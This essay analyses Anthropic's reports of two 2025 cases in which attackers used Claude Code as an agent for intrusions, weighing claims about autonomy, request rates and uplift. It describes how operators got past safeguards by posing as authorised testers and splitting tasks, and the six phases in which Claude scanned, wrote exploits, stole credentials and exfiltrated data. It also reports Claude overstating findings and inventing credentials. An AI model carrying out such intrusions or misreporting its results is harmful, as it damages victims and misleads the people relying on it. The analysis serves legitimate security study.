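# Disputed accounts of AI-enabled cyber intrusions in 2025

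## The campaign Anthropic reported in November 2025

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic had detected the group on its own service two months earlier. It counted roughly 30 targets and "a handful" of successful break-ins, and estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, a figure that readers interpreted in quite different ways. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic's full account of the case, presents the campaign as the first documented cyberattack to run at scale largely without human intervention.

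Hackers had used AI models before this campaign, mostly as assistants. Royal Hansen, a vice president at Google, told two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives in December 2025 that government-backed hackers had until recently used generative AI mainly for troubleshooting, research and writing. His testimony is printed in the hearing record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). In an August 2025 post, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), Anthropic described a more serious case, a large extortion operation that relied on Claude Code, the company's tool for writing and running software. Anthropic labels the criminal behind the operation GTG-2002 and says humans still directed the work closely.

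In November, Anthropic went further and said that an AI model had performed most of the steps of several intrusions. An intrusion is an unauthorised entry into a computer network, together with what the intruder does inside it. Anthropic said that humans chose the targets and gave permission at a few points.

Readers disagreed about how much of this account to believe and what would follow if it were all true. Nearly everything the public knows about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which sells the model and named no victims. The description also changed as others repeated it. Smith (2025), in *Anthropic says it ‘disrupted’ what it calls ‘the first documented case’*, a Fortune story published the following day, kept the company's boldest phrases in quotation marks and relied on Anthropic's statements for the facts of the attack. Two weeks later, three Republican chairmen asked Anthropic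 to testify. The headline of the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) described the operation as "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", which was milder than the company's wording. At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner used stronger wording, calling it the first known AI-powered cyberattack by the Chinese government against the United States. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, had described the targets as foreign governments and global companies.

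### What Anthropic could see

In November, Anthropic published a threat report, which is a company's public account of malicious activity it has detected, usually on its own service. Claude worked in this campaign as an agent, a model that runs in a loop with software tools. The model picks an action, a tool performs it and returns the result as text, and the model picks the next action. Because the model's side of that loop runs through Anthropic's servers, the company could in principle read the operators' instructions, the commands Claude issued and whatever the tools sent back, including material from inside a victim's network.

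Anthropic briefly acknowledges that it has visibility only into Claude usage. It could not directly observe the victims' networks, or what the operators did by hand or with another company's model. It notified the affected organisations and shared information with them, but it does not mention receiving any records from them.

Some of the process behind such reports has since become public. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards found some of these accounts, and human investigators found others. Anthropic's staff wrote a summary of the activity they observed on each account, and the later analysis used those summaries. The cases that Anthropic publishes at length are a narrower selection. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026),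 the company's September 2026 threat report, describes its cases as the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. Anthropic calls the group behind the November case GTG-1002. According to the same report, GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", the company's internal name for an actor it has seen abusing AI.

Graham gave the House subcommittees the fullest account of how Anthropic noticed the campaign. The company runs several systems that look for suspicious use, including classifiers (programs that score traffic for signs of hacking) and YARA rules, which security teams use to describe telltale patterns. In mid-September 2025 one of these systems raised an alarm, and human investigators took over. By his estimate, this was within two weeks of the group's first confirmed offensive activity. Over the next ten days Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them,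 notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also shared technical traces of the attackers with partners, including other AI developers, but left them out of the public report. Graham clarified to the members that the group had used Claude through accounts, as customers do, and that nobody had broken into Anthropic itself.

### Claude, the tools and the framework

Guru and colleagues report that the operators ran Claude Code on a machine with Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with many programs for penetration testing. Penetration testers break into a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. To let Claude use such programs, the operators relied on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic had introduced in November 2024. Under MCP, a small server program for each tool gives the model a list of the tool's operations, passes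 along the model's requests and returns the results. A model with the right MCP servers can therefore start a scan or open a web page itself, whereas a chatbot without such tools could only tell a person how to do so.

GTG-1002 had several such servers. Some let Claude run commands remotely on dedicated testing machines, and others let it operate a web browser, analyze code, systematically test suspected weaknesses and confirm from outside that an attempt had worked. The tools Claude reached through them were mostly ordinary. Anthropic lists network scanners, database exploitation programs, password crackers and suites for taking apart compiled software, and says the operation relied overwhelmingly on such open-source tools and very little on malware the group had made itself. Graham told the subcommittees that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new attack technique.

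GTG-1002 built a framework, which is software that surrounds a model and splits up a task, calls tools, keeps records and starts the next step. According to Anthropic, the framework tracked each attack's progress, moved it from one phase to the next and gathered results over many sessions, some of them days apart. It ran multiple instances of Claude at once, each with a limited job such as scanning for weaknesses or checking whether a password worked.

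Anthropic describes Claude's role in the operation in two ways that do not quite match. In one paragraph, Claude is the orchestrator, which breaks a complex attack into separate tasks for other instances of Claude. In the next, Claude is an "execution engine" inside a larger automated system, and the framework's logic does the sequencing. Both can be true if one instance of Claude did the planning while conventional code tracked progress. But Anthropic does not say how much of the operation was directed by code that humans had written beforehand, which readers would need to know to judge who ran it.

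### The six phases

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases, with human involvement heaviest at the beginning. In the first phase, target selection, human operators entered a target and the framework then set Claude to work on several targets in parallel. Claude contributed almost nothing to the choice of targets. Early targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. To get past Claude's safeguards, the operators misrepresented the work as authorised defensive testing and split it into pieces that each looked harmless. Graham also gave this as a reason detection took as long as it did.

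The second phase was reconnaissance, which means finding out what systems a target has and which of them an outsider can reach, before trying to get in. Claude catalogued each target's infrastructure, examined how its systems check users' identities and noted possible weaknesses, partly by operating a browser. It kept the work on each target separate. Anthropic says that Claude did this without human guidance once the operators had ordered it, and that it recorded hundreds of services and endpoints (the addresses at which a system accepts requests). In one of the successful intrusions, Claude also mapped the internal network across several ranges of addresses and identified databases and workflow systems as the most valuable machines. Such mapping normally requires access to the network, so the phases must have overlapped, although they are numbered in order. The operators received a summary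 of Claude's findings and decided where to go next.

In the third phase, Claude searched for a flaw that would let the group in and wrote an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of such a flaw. In an example that Anthropic gives with times, Claude scanned the target, found a flaw that allows an outsider to make a server send requests on the outsider's behalf, looked up ways to exploit it and wrote a tailored exploit. It checked that the exploit worked by getting a response from the target, then wrote up the result. At this point the operation reached what Anthropic calls an authorization gate, where it waits for a human to review results and allow the next step. A human operator read Claude's findings and recommendations and approved the exploitation. Claude then used the exploit to gain a foothold and began to list the services inside the network.

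The whole sequence took Claude one to four hours and the human two to ten minutes. Claude tried the exploit on the live target, at least far enough to get a response, before anyone approved it. The later approval covered only the use of the exploit for entry.

In the fourth phase, once it had permission to proceed, Claude gathered credentials, meaning usernames, passwords and digital certificates. It queried internal services, extracted certificates from configuration files and tried the credentials on internal programming interfaces, databases, stores of packaged software and logging systems. Intruders use such credentials for lateral movement, which Graham explained to the subcommittees as gaining access to new areas of the target's system. An intruder who enters through a minor web server usually wants something stored elsewhere and has to reach it from inside. The phase produced a map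 of the internal network showing which credentials worked on which machines and with what privileges.

Anthropic's wording is again ambiguous about the human role in lateral movement. In its overview of the campaign, Anthropic says the operators authorised the use of harvested credentials for lateral movement. In its description of that phase, it says they reviewed the credentials and authorised access to "particularly sensitive" systems. If the narrower wording is accurate, Claude could have moved between ordinary machines without an operator's approval.

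According to Anthropic, Claude acted most autonomously in the fifth phase, data collection. In the attack on one technology company, the operators directed Claude to query databases, extract data, search the results for proprietary information and sort what it found by intelligence value. Claude took user credentials, system configurations and sensitive operational data from other victims. The phase ended with exfiltration, the transfer of data from the victim's network to the intruder.

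In a second worked example, Claude logged in to a single database with stolen credentials, mapped its structure, extracted account details and password hashes (scrambled forms of the passwords), and identified the accounts with the highest privileges. It created a hidden account so the group could return, then downloaded the results, sorted them by sensitivity and usefulness, and wrote a summary. This took Claude two to six hours. The human operator spent five to twenty minutes on a review at the end and approved the final targets for exfiltration.

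Here too the order raises a question, because the download to a "local system" comes before the human's review, and Anthropic does not specify whose system it means. MITRE, an American nonprofit organisation that maintains a widely used public catalogue of attackers' techniques, has an entry for the campaign based on Anthropic's account. It classifies this step as staging data on local systems before exfiltration. On that reading, the data had not yet left the victim when the human reviewed it, and the final approval determined what the group took. If the system was the operators' own, the approval came after the theft and could only determine what they kept.

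The sixth phase, documentation and handoff, ran alongside all the others. Claude wrote structured files recording the services it discovered, the credentials and data it collected, the methods it used and the progress of each attack. With these files, one operator could take over from another, and an attack could resume after an interruption. The framework could also use them to plan its next steps. Anthropic describes no human role in producing this documentation. It also says the group seems to have given other teams its lasting access to some victims for longer operations, after the initial collection met its goals.

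### The reported scale

Anthropic's report calls the roughly 30 targets "entities", while Graham's written statement at one point calls them "systems", which need not be the same thing. Graham said most of the attempts failed. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions but has never given an exact number. Its November report lists major technology corporations and government agencies among the confirmed victims, and its later account, by Guru and colleagues, lists government and critical infrastructure targets across several countries.

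The best-known figure for human involvement, "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign", comes from Anthropic's shorter post of 13 November 2025, a plain-language summary with the same title as the full report. The full report lists the kinds of decision, which were whether to move from reconnaissance to active exploitation, whether to use harvested credentials, and what data to take and keep, but it doesn't count them. The number is also ambiguous, because Anthropic uses "campaign" both for the whole operation and for the work against a single target. "Per hacking campaign" suggests the second meaning. In that case, the operators would have made four to six critical decisions for each target where the attack went through every stage, and presumably fewer for the many targets where Claude never got in.

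Anthropic also corrected the post on 14 November. The original version gave the rate at the peak of the attack as thousands of requests per second. Anthropic changed this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second", which is lower by a factor of at least several hundred. The corrected rate agrees with the full report, which describes sustained rates of multiple operations per second.

The campaign was less remarkable for its variety of techniques. MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue sorts attackers' actions into 14 broad tactics, such as reconnaissance or exfiltration, and several hundred narrower techniques. Guru and colleagues found that GTG-1002 had used Claude for 30 techniques across 13 tactics. The median account in their data used 16 techniques, but dozens of actors they rated medium risk had a profile comparable to GTG-1002's, and several low-risk actors used more than 30 techniques.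 Yet the group scored 100 out of 100 on Anthropic's own risk scale and was the most dangerous the company had yet observed. Guru and colleagues attribute the score to how the group linked the steps together, with Claude executing commands and choosing what to do next, whereas other actors had asked it for scripts.

### What Anthropic observed and what it inferred

Anthropic's report mixes what its staff could read in their own records with what they concluded from those records. The records included the accounts used, the operators' instructions, the commands that Claude issued, the documentation it wrote, and the number and timing of its requests. Staff could also compare how much data went into the model with how much text came out.

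Anthropic inferred the degree of autonomy from "operational tempo, request volumes, and activity patterns". Its argument is roughly that requests arrived at a sustained rate of several per second, faster than a person could have typed them or read the answers, so software must have been driving the model. It also argues that Claude must have been analysing the stolen data rather than writing explanations for a human reader, because large amounts of data went in and comparatively little text came out. Anthropic writes that the tempo "proves" the use of an autonomous model, but this is still an inference from traffic, since nobody at Anthropic watched the operators work. The estimate that humans contributed 10 to 20 percent of the effort is also an inference from traffic, as is Graham's preliminary estimate that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one human manager.

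The successful intrusions fall somewhere in between. Anthropic says that it validated them but does not say how, and the method matters because Claude sometimes reported successes to its operators that it had not had. The company says only that "evidence suggests" access was handed off to other teams. The attribution to the Chinese state is also an inference. Anthropic holds it with high confidence, and MITRE describes it as a "likely China nexus". Graham based it first on technical evidence from the network the group used to disguise its access to Claude, and then on the choice of targets and the operators' working hours.

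Anthropic considers it likely that attackers use other leading AI models in similar ways, although it can see only how its own are used. It also says that the barriers to sophisticated cyberattacks have dropped substantially and that less experienced groups may now be able to carry out attacks of this size. In November 2025 these claims were generalisations from one well-resourced group. Ten months later, Anthropic reported that the group's way of operating had spread to every class of actor it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. That finding concerns later cases and again comes from Anthropic's own service.

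Many readers accepted every observation in the November report and still disputed most of its conclusions. They disagreed about whether an operation counts as autonomous when humans pick the targets and approve each escalation, and about what the 80 to 90 percent was a percentage of. Another question was whether the same people, with the same open-source tools, would have got into the same handful of networks without Claude. Specialists call that difference uplift, and its size cannot be determined just from an account of what Claude did during an attack. It was also unclear whether anyone outside Anthropic could check the story, since no victims were named and no technical traces were published, and whether GTG-1002 showed how attackers in general had begun to work by the autumn of 2025 or was the most striking case that one company happened to catch.

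## How autonomous the campaign was

Autonomy, in the sense that matters for GTG-1002, is how far an AI chooses and carries out steps without human direction. This differs from automation, such as a scanner that checks ten thousand servers overnight for an outdated program without anyone's help but only follows a list somebody wrote. Anthropic's evidence for autonomy also includes facts about the campaign's speed and scale, which are distinct from both autonomy and automation.

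*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) sharply distinguishes automation from autonomy. Mayoral-Vilches is a roboticist whose company, Alias Robotics, develops hacking agents. He defines automation as carrying out predefined tasks without human intervention, as when a factory robot repeats one weld thousands of times. Autonomy requires adapting to situations that the designers never programmed. An older web scanner crawls a site and flags whatever matches known patterns, whereas an AI agent can pick out promising parts of the site, write an exploit for one of them and interpret the response.

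*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement", whether or not it adapts. In one of the paper's examples, an agent whose only tool is a calculator has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day unsupervised, though it can do very little. Mayoral-Vilches would presumably call that agent automated. A third definition, in *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (2025), combines adaptive behaviour with the level of human intervention. Readers who judge autonomy only by adaptation and readers who judge it only by human involvement can accept the same facts about GTG-1002 and still disagree about how autonomous the campaign was, since Claude may have adapted a great deal between human reviews.

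Autonomy is separate from speed, which is how quickly the steps follow one another, and scale, which is how many targets an attacker can work on at once. A ten-line script that tries a stolen password on a thousand accounts is fast and works on a large scale, but it makes no choices. A model that spends a day on one server and chooses every step itself is much more autonomous, even though it is slow and has only one target.

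### What the 80 to 90 percent was a share of

Anthropic has given its figure of 80 to 90 percent as a share of different things. Its full report put Claude's share at 80 to 90 percent of "tactical operations" and later of "all tactical work", while its shorter post said "the campaign". According to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*, Graham put the share at upward of 80 to 90 percent of the human tasks that an effective attack requires when he spoke at the December hearing. US senators Hassan and Ernst went further in a letter about the attack, writing that Claude had executed 80 to 90 percent of the operation "without any human involvement".

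Anthropic's estimate that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work covers only tactical work. Anthropic describes the humans' role as strategic and supervisory, so the estimate excludes choosing targets and giving approvals. Yet the company also puts human involvement at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort", which is exactly the remainder. The two figures are consistent only if the strategic work took almost no effort.

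Anthropic shows no calculation for the estimate. Its two worked examples, breaking in and emptying a database, list steps and times, which allow a rough comparison of different ways to count. The last two rows of the table use invented numbers.

| What is counted | Claude's share | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Time, break-in example | 86–99% | 1–4 hours for Claude, 2–10 minutes for the human |
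| Time, database example | 86–99% | 2–6 hours for Claude, 5–20 minutes for the human |
| Listed steps, break-in example | 88% | 14 of 16 |
| Listed steps, database example | 82% | 9 of 11 |
| Approvals to escalate | 0% | All human |
| Choice of targets | About 0% | Claude's involvement was "minimal" |
| Hours including the framework, 30 targets | 47% | Hypothetical |
| Hours including the framework, 300 targets | 86% | Hypothetical |

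For the break-in, Claude's share of the time would be lowest if its shortest run went with the longest human review (60 of 70 minutes, or 86 percent), and highest if its longest run went with the shortest review (240 of 242 minutes, or 99 percent). Neither pairing is very likely. If short runs went with short reviews and long runs with long ones, Claude's share was between 95 and 97 percent in both examples, which is more than Anthropic claimed. The published estimate therefore probably either includes human work outside these two examples or measures something other than time.

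Time is a poor measure of autonomy. A conventional scanner that takes five minutes to set up and then runs for eight hours also operates without a human 99 percent of the time. Claude presumably spent some of its hours waiting for ordinary tools to finish.

The step counts fall within Anthropic's range, but this may well be a coincidence, because the counts depend on how the work is divided into steps. Anthropic lists "scans target infrastructure" and "enumerates services and endpoints" separately, but another writer could have merged them. In each example, the human's part counts as two steps, a review and an approval, regardless of how much thought went into them.

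Judging autonomy by who chose the targets and gave approvals leads to the opposite result. These steps took little time, but a person had to name a target before an attack could start and agree before it could proceed to exploitation. A skeptic can fairly say that humans made every decision about who was attacked and how far the attack went. Claude made far more decisions, though smaller ones, such as which weakness to pursue, which password to try on which machine and which records looked valuable. Nobody has published a count of them. Anthropic describes Claude's lateral movement as "self-directed targeting based on discovered infrastructure", so some of these choices also affected how far an attack spread.

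People also built the framework before the first attack, and Anthropic hasn't said how long this took. Suppose two engineers worked on it for four weeks, or 320 hours in all, and the group then attacked 30 targets, with ten hours of work by Claude and half an hour by an operator on each. Claude would have worked 300 hours and the operators 15. Claude's share of the total would be 95 percent without the framework and 47 percent with it. If the group went on to attack 300 targets with the same software, the share including the framework would rise to 86 percent, because the engineers do their work only once. The framework therefore belongs in any account of who did the work in September 2025, but it matters much less to a forecast of what the same group could do over several years.

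### What the request rate can show

Anthropic mainly argues that the operation's tempo "proves" its autonomy. It had to correct the rate it first gave, from thousands of requests per second to "often multiple per second".

The number of requests in progress at any moment equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the time each one takes. If each request takes five seconds, the group would have had 10,000 in progress at once at 2,000 requests per second, which would have been an extraordinary operation. At three per second, it would have had 15, or one for every two of its roughly 30 targets. A few programmers with several coding agents each could produce three requests per second. *Rate limits*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, gives the example of a limit of 60 requests per minute, which the company might enforce as one per second, a third of that rate.

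The correction did not reach everyone. Technology Magazine (2026) still printed "thousands of requests per second" in its January issue.

Even the corrected rate of several requests per second is too fast for someone copying and pasting from chatbot conversations. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, recalled that hackers were still working that way in March 2025. In an agent's loop, however, the result of each tool goes back to the model as a new request, so one typed instruction can set off a long chain of requests without further human action, as happens when a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. A high rate therefore shows that software was sending the requests, but not how often a person stopped the chain, read the results and changed direction.

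It is also unclear how long the chains ran. Anthropic calls the request rate "sustained" but doesn't give a duration. At three requests per second, 3,000 requests take less than 17 minutes.

The operators' working hours are some evidence against a high degree of autonomy. Klein said that the group worked mostly from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop during a Chinese holiday, a pattern Anthropic used to help identify the group as Chinese. A system that needs almost no human attention could run through the night and the weekend, but Claude's activity seems to have followed the operators' hours, though they may just have preferred to be at their desks when approvals came up.

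The greatest weakness of the tempo argument is that speed doesn't distinguish autonomy from automation, since conventional software also works faster than people. GTG-1002's framework could have sent Claude a fixed series of prompts at several per second, with the order of the attack written into the code beforehand. Evidence against this has to come from what Claude did with the results. In Anthropic's break-in example, Claude wrote and tested an exploit for a flaw it had just found, which would be hard to script in advance for a network nobody had yet seen. This is better evidence of autonomy than any request rate, although it is a single example that Anthropic selected.

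Anthropic's other argument relies on the large amount of data that went into the model and the small amount of text that came out, and it is no stronger. That disparity would be expected whether or not people were reading the results, because a summary written for a human reader also has a large input and a small output. In the database example, Claude finished with a summary report, and an operator then reviewed its findings.

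### The human work behind the framework

In the post, Anthropic described the campaign as a large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention". Klein gave a more qualified account in *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, an article in the trade publication CyberScoop. He called the campaign the most autonomous misuse his team had seen, but said that people had to build the framework before any of it could run, and that "the hardest part of this entire system was building this framework". CyberScoop lists scripting, setting up servers and substantial backend development among the work involved. Connecting Claude to its hacking tools took further planning and coding.

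Klein also said that after Claude catalogued a target's systems, it sent the list to a human and waited for a review before starting penetration testing. Anthropic's break-in example does not show this review; Claude goes from scanning to a tested exploit before the human appears. The example may leave out a routine check, or the procedure may have varied between targets. CyberScoop counted at least four steps in Anthropic's diagram of the attack where a human checks Claude's output or sends Claude back to work.

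Klein told CyberScoop that the operation needed a human operator, and that this was why Anthropic had called it "not fully automatic or fully agentic". That phrase does not appear in either of Anthropic's November publications, although the company called Claude's errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Klein had told the Wall Street Journal that the hackers attacked "literally with the click of a button", and VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's AI was jailbroken to become a weapon* repeated the remark. This is compatible with what he told CyberScoop, because the click came after the hackers had done the building. A longer version of the quotation, in Technology Magazine, gives examples of what the operators told Claude at the critical points. Some simply give or refuse permission, such as "Yes, continue" and "Don't continue". Another, "Oh, that doesn't look right, Claude, are you sure?",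 would come from an operator who had read the output and knew enough to doubt it.

Anthropic says Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check all its results carefully. It is hard to see how they did this in the two to ten minutes that Anthropic attributes to the human in the break-in example. Some of the checking was probably automatic. The framework had a tool that listened for a signal from the target when an exploit worked, and software can test a stolen password by trying to log in. Software would find it much harder to judge whether a document is secret or valuable. If people spent hours on that, neither example includes the time.

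"Without substantial human intervention" is therefore a reasonable description of one run of the framework, measured in hours, but a poor one of the whole operation, which included the engineering beforehand and checking that nobody has measured. The House Committee on Homeland Security's phrase, "partially autonomous", is closer to Klein's account.

### Where the campaign falls on a scale

Engineers have long graded autonomy in steps. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment, and the car industry has a well-known scale for self-driving vehicles. For AI agents, TrustX adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, which depend on what the user does:

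1. As an operator, the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the tasks with the agent and can take over at any time.
3. As a consultant, the user gives feedback and direction while the agent leads.
4. As an approver, the user steps in only when the agent meets an obstacle it cannot resolve or needs permission for a consequential action.
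5. As an observer, the user can watch and can switch the agent off, but has no other influence.

These are roles for the human. Some other scales name the AI's role, which can cause confusion. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, includes one in which "AI as a consultant" is a low level of autonomy, where the AI contributes only when a human calls on it.

GTG-1002's operators were closest to approvers (level 4), since Claude worked for hours and then stopped at set points for a yes or no. They seem more like consultants (level 3) when they reviewed the reconnaissance and decided where to go next, and when they asked Claude whether it was sure. Level 4 with some features of level 3 therefore seems about right. Level 5 doesn't fit, because the operators could redirect the attack and did.

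Two facts that skeptics stress do not affect this rating. The first is that humans chose the targets, but the user makes the initial request at every level of the scale. The second is that humans built the framework. Feng and colleagues define an agent as the whole software system around one or more models, and they treat autonomy as a decision its developers make. On their view, the engineers of GTG-1002 set the level of autonomy when they wrote the framework. The rating therefore applies to the framework and Claude together, and Claude alone in a chat window would rate much lower.

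Mayoral-Vilches is stricter. He rates the autonomy of security software from 0 to 5 and argues that a human who can veto an action at any point is part of the system's decision-making, which rules out level 5. He puts a system that cannot proceed without human approval at level 3 at most, which he calls semi-autonomous. He developed this view partly in response to XBOW, an AI penetration tester that reached the top of a leaderboard for finding software flaws. Its makers advertised it as fully autonomous, with no human input needed, but their security team reviewed its findings before submitting them. By the same rule, GTG-1002's approval points would put the campaign at level 3. The scale is an imperfect fit for espionage because level 4 includes repairing the weaknesses a system finds, which spies have no reason to do.

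Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* quotes two academics who disagreed about how autonomous the campaign was. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks themselves trivial but found it frightening that the orchestration was "largely self-driven by the AI". Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, saw "a hybrid model", closer to advanced automation than to true autonomy, because humans supervised the critical decisions and had to correct Claude's errors. Wilkes's view depends on how much of the sequencing Claude did and how much the framework's ordinary code did, which Anthropic left unclear, while Mitrokotsa's depends on whether the humans were really needed.

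Feng and colleagues propose a way to test how much human help an agent needs. An evaluator first runs the agent with no help. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, the evaluator repeats the task and allows approvals, then consultation, and so on until the agent reaches that rate. The least help it needs to succeed determines its autonomy level. No one has reported such a test of GTG-1002's framework, so we know how much the operators intervened but not how much they had to. Some of the intervention was probably unavoidable, given the invented credentials. The operators may have chosen to require approval before exfiltration, since spies have their own reasons to be careful about what they take.

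The approvals may also have been a formality. Feng and colleagues worry that a user who only approves will lose interest and start "rubber stamping", and they point out that an agent that needs one simple approval to do something harmful is about as risky as an agent that needs none. This is the best argument for treating Anthropic's report as alarming even if the skeptics are right about human involvement. But it holds only if the approvals were easy to give. If an operator had to notice that a finding was false before approving the next step, the approval took skill, and removing the operator would have made the attacks less effective.

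### Tentler's objection

Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted the account on different grounds. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), he said he refused to believe that attackers could get these models to "jump through hoops that nobody else can". He asked why the models gave attackers what they wanted 90 percent of the time, while everyone else had to put up with "ass-kissing, stonewalling, and acid trips" (flattery, refusals and hallucinations). Ars Technica adds that defenders and developers of legitimate software kept reporting only incremental gains from AI, which makes it odd that criminals and spies would get so much more out of it.

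Part of the objection rests on a misreading of the 80 to 90 percent figure, which measures Claude's share of the work, not how often it succeeded or obeyed. Claude could have done that share even if it refused often and failed at most of what it tried, and most of the attempted intrusions did fail.

Anthropic's account also includes hallucinations. Claude was still useful, plausibly because the attackers could tolerate its errors. A penetration tester owes a client an accurate report, and a developer has to maintain the code afterwards, but a spy with 30 targets may be satisfied with a few successes and can discard the failures. Automatic checks also help, as XBOW's developers had found. According to Mayoral-Vilches, when their system flagged a website as likely to run an attacker's code, a separate program loaded the page in a browser to see whether the code ran.

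The stonewalling is harder to explain, because GTG-1002's operators got past it by posing as security testers and splitting up the attack, while Tentler's colleagues really do work for security firms and can truthfully tell Claude so. The most likely reason is that splitting the attack hid its overall purpose from each instance of Claude. An honest tester has no reason to hide the purpose of the work, and may set off more refusals by explaining it. The attackers could also rephrase a request and try again with little effort. Anthropic did not report how often Claude refused, so these explanations remain guesses. There is also a selection effect, since a group that got only refusals would not have become the subject of a threat report.

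The claim that nobody else could do this was already doubtful by November 2025. XBOW had built a system that found many real flaws, and researchers at New York University had used a commercial model to automate large parts of a ransomware attack, as CyberScoop noted. XBOW needed a purpose-built framework, and its team spent months tuning the system. Tentler compared the attackers with people who use a model more or less as it comes. If Klein is right about where the effort went, the fairer comparison is with a professional team that has spent as long on its software as GTG-1002 did.

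### The extortion case of August 2025

Anthropic's claim that the November campaign was new depends on a comparison with GTG-2002, a criminal it had described three months earlier in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). GTG-2002 used Claude Code to steal organisations' data and threatened to publish it unless they paid. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Ransom demands occasionally exceeded $500,000.

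The criminal used Claude at almost every stage. Claude scanned thousands of VPN endpoints (the gateways through which staff log in from outside), helped steal credentials inside the networks, and disguised malicious programs as Microsoft tools. After the theft, it went through the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, then wrote ransom notes that cited each victim's own figures and the regulations the victim might have broken. The criminal kept standing instructions in a text file that Claude Code reads as background to every request. The file contained preferred methods of attack, rules for ranking targets, and a cover story about authorised security testing.

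In August, Anthropic emphasised Claude's autonomy. It said the instructions given to Claude were "simply a preferential guide" and that Claude made "both tactical and strategic decisions", including how to penetrate networks, what data to take and how to word the demands. Klein told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. By November, Anthropic was using the same case as its example of limited autonomy, writing that "humans remained very much in the loop directing operations" and noting that the intrusions had begun with already compromised VPNs.

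The two descriptions can be reconciled. "End-to-end" can mean that Claude took part from the first scan to the ransom note, even if a person directed every stage. Parts of the August report support this reading. For the phase in which the criminal got into networks, Anthropic describes Claude's role as "direct operational support" and "guidance", which suggests it was assisting a person at a keyboard.

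The word "strategic" is harder to reconcile. In August, Anthropic wrote that AI was making both tactical and strategic decisions about "targeting, exploitation, and monetization". In November, it described strategy as the humans' part of the work and said Claude had contributed almost nothing to the choice of targets. By Anthropic's own account, then, Claude had more autonomy in choosing victims in the case reported in August, which the company later called the less autonomous of the two. The August report also contains a mock-up of a session summary, which Anthropic wrote as an illustration and not as a record of what happened. In it, the criminal has disabled confirmations and wants Claude to move to the next victim once it has finished with the last. The mock-up has no approval points like those GTG-1002 built into its framework.

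By September, Claude seems to have been working longer between human instructions and on more targets at once. A framework that keeps track of 30 attacks and starts the next step by itself is a real advance over one person directing Claude Code from a terminal. Anthropic's wording hardly conveys this advance, because the company had already called the criminal's integration of AI into the attack "unprecedented" and the practice "a fundamental shift" in August, and it used both expressions again for GTG-1002. Anthropic did not report what percentage of the work Claude did for GTG-2002 or how many decisions humans made, so readers cannot calculate how much more of the work Claude did for GTG-1002.

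## What the AI added to the attackers' abilities

Measuring uplift requires comparing what attackers achieved with AI to what the same attackers would have achieved without it. Nobody knows what GTG-1002 would have done in September 2025 with only its own staff and scripts.

Hackers automated much of their work long before language models, so older scripts might have done some of the tasks that Claude did. Suppose an intrusion consists of 100 tasks and Claude does 90 of them. If the group's older scripts could have done 70, Claude reduces the tasks left for people from 30 to 10, a saving of 20. So even if Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, it may have saved people a great deal of labour or fairly little, depending on how much the group's older scripts could have done.

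How much an AI adds to attackers' abilities is also separate from how autonomously it works. An AI can work alone for weeks and add little. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group whose thirteen agents ran on a schedule, with no human involved, and downloaded publicly accessible material such as military contract postings. Ordinary web crawlers could do much of this. An AI can also add a great deal while a person directs every step, for instance by writing code the person could not have written. Anthropic calls autonomy and harm "separate axes" and notes that humans directed every step in several of the most serious compromises it reported.

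Researchers can measure how much AI adds to people's abilities by comparing a group that has it with a control group that doesn't, but GTG-1002's campaign had no control group. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had access to language models with novices who had only the internet. Accuracy was about 5 percent in the control group and over 17 percent in the group with the models. On one long-form virology test, however, the two groups did about equally well, so a large average gain can hide tasks on which AI adds nothing.

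### Three kinds of uplift

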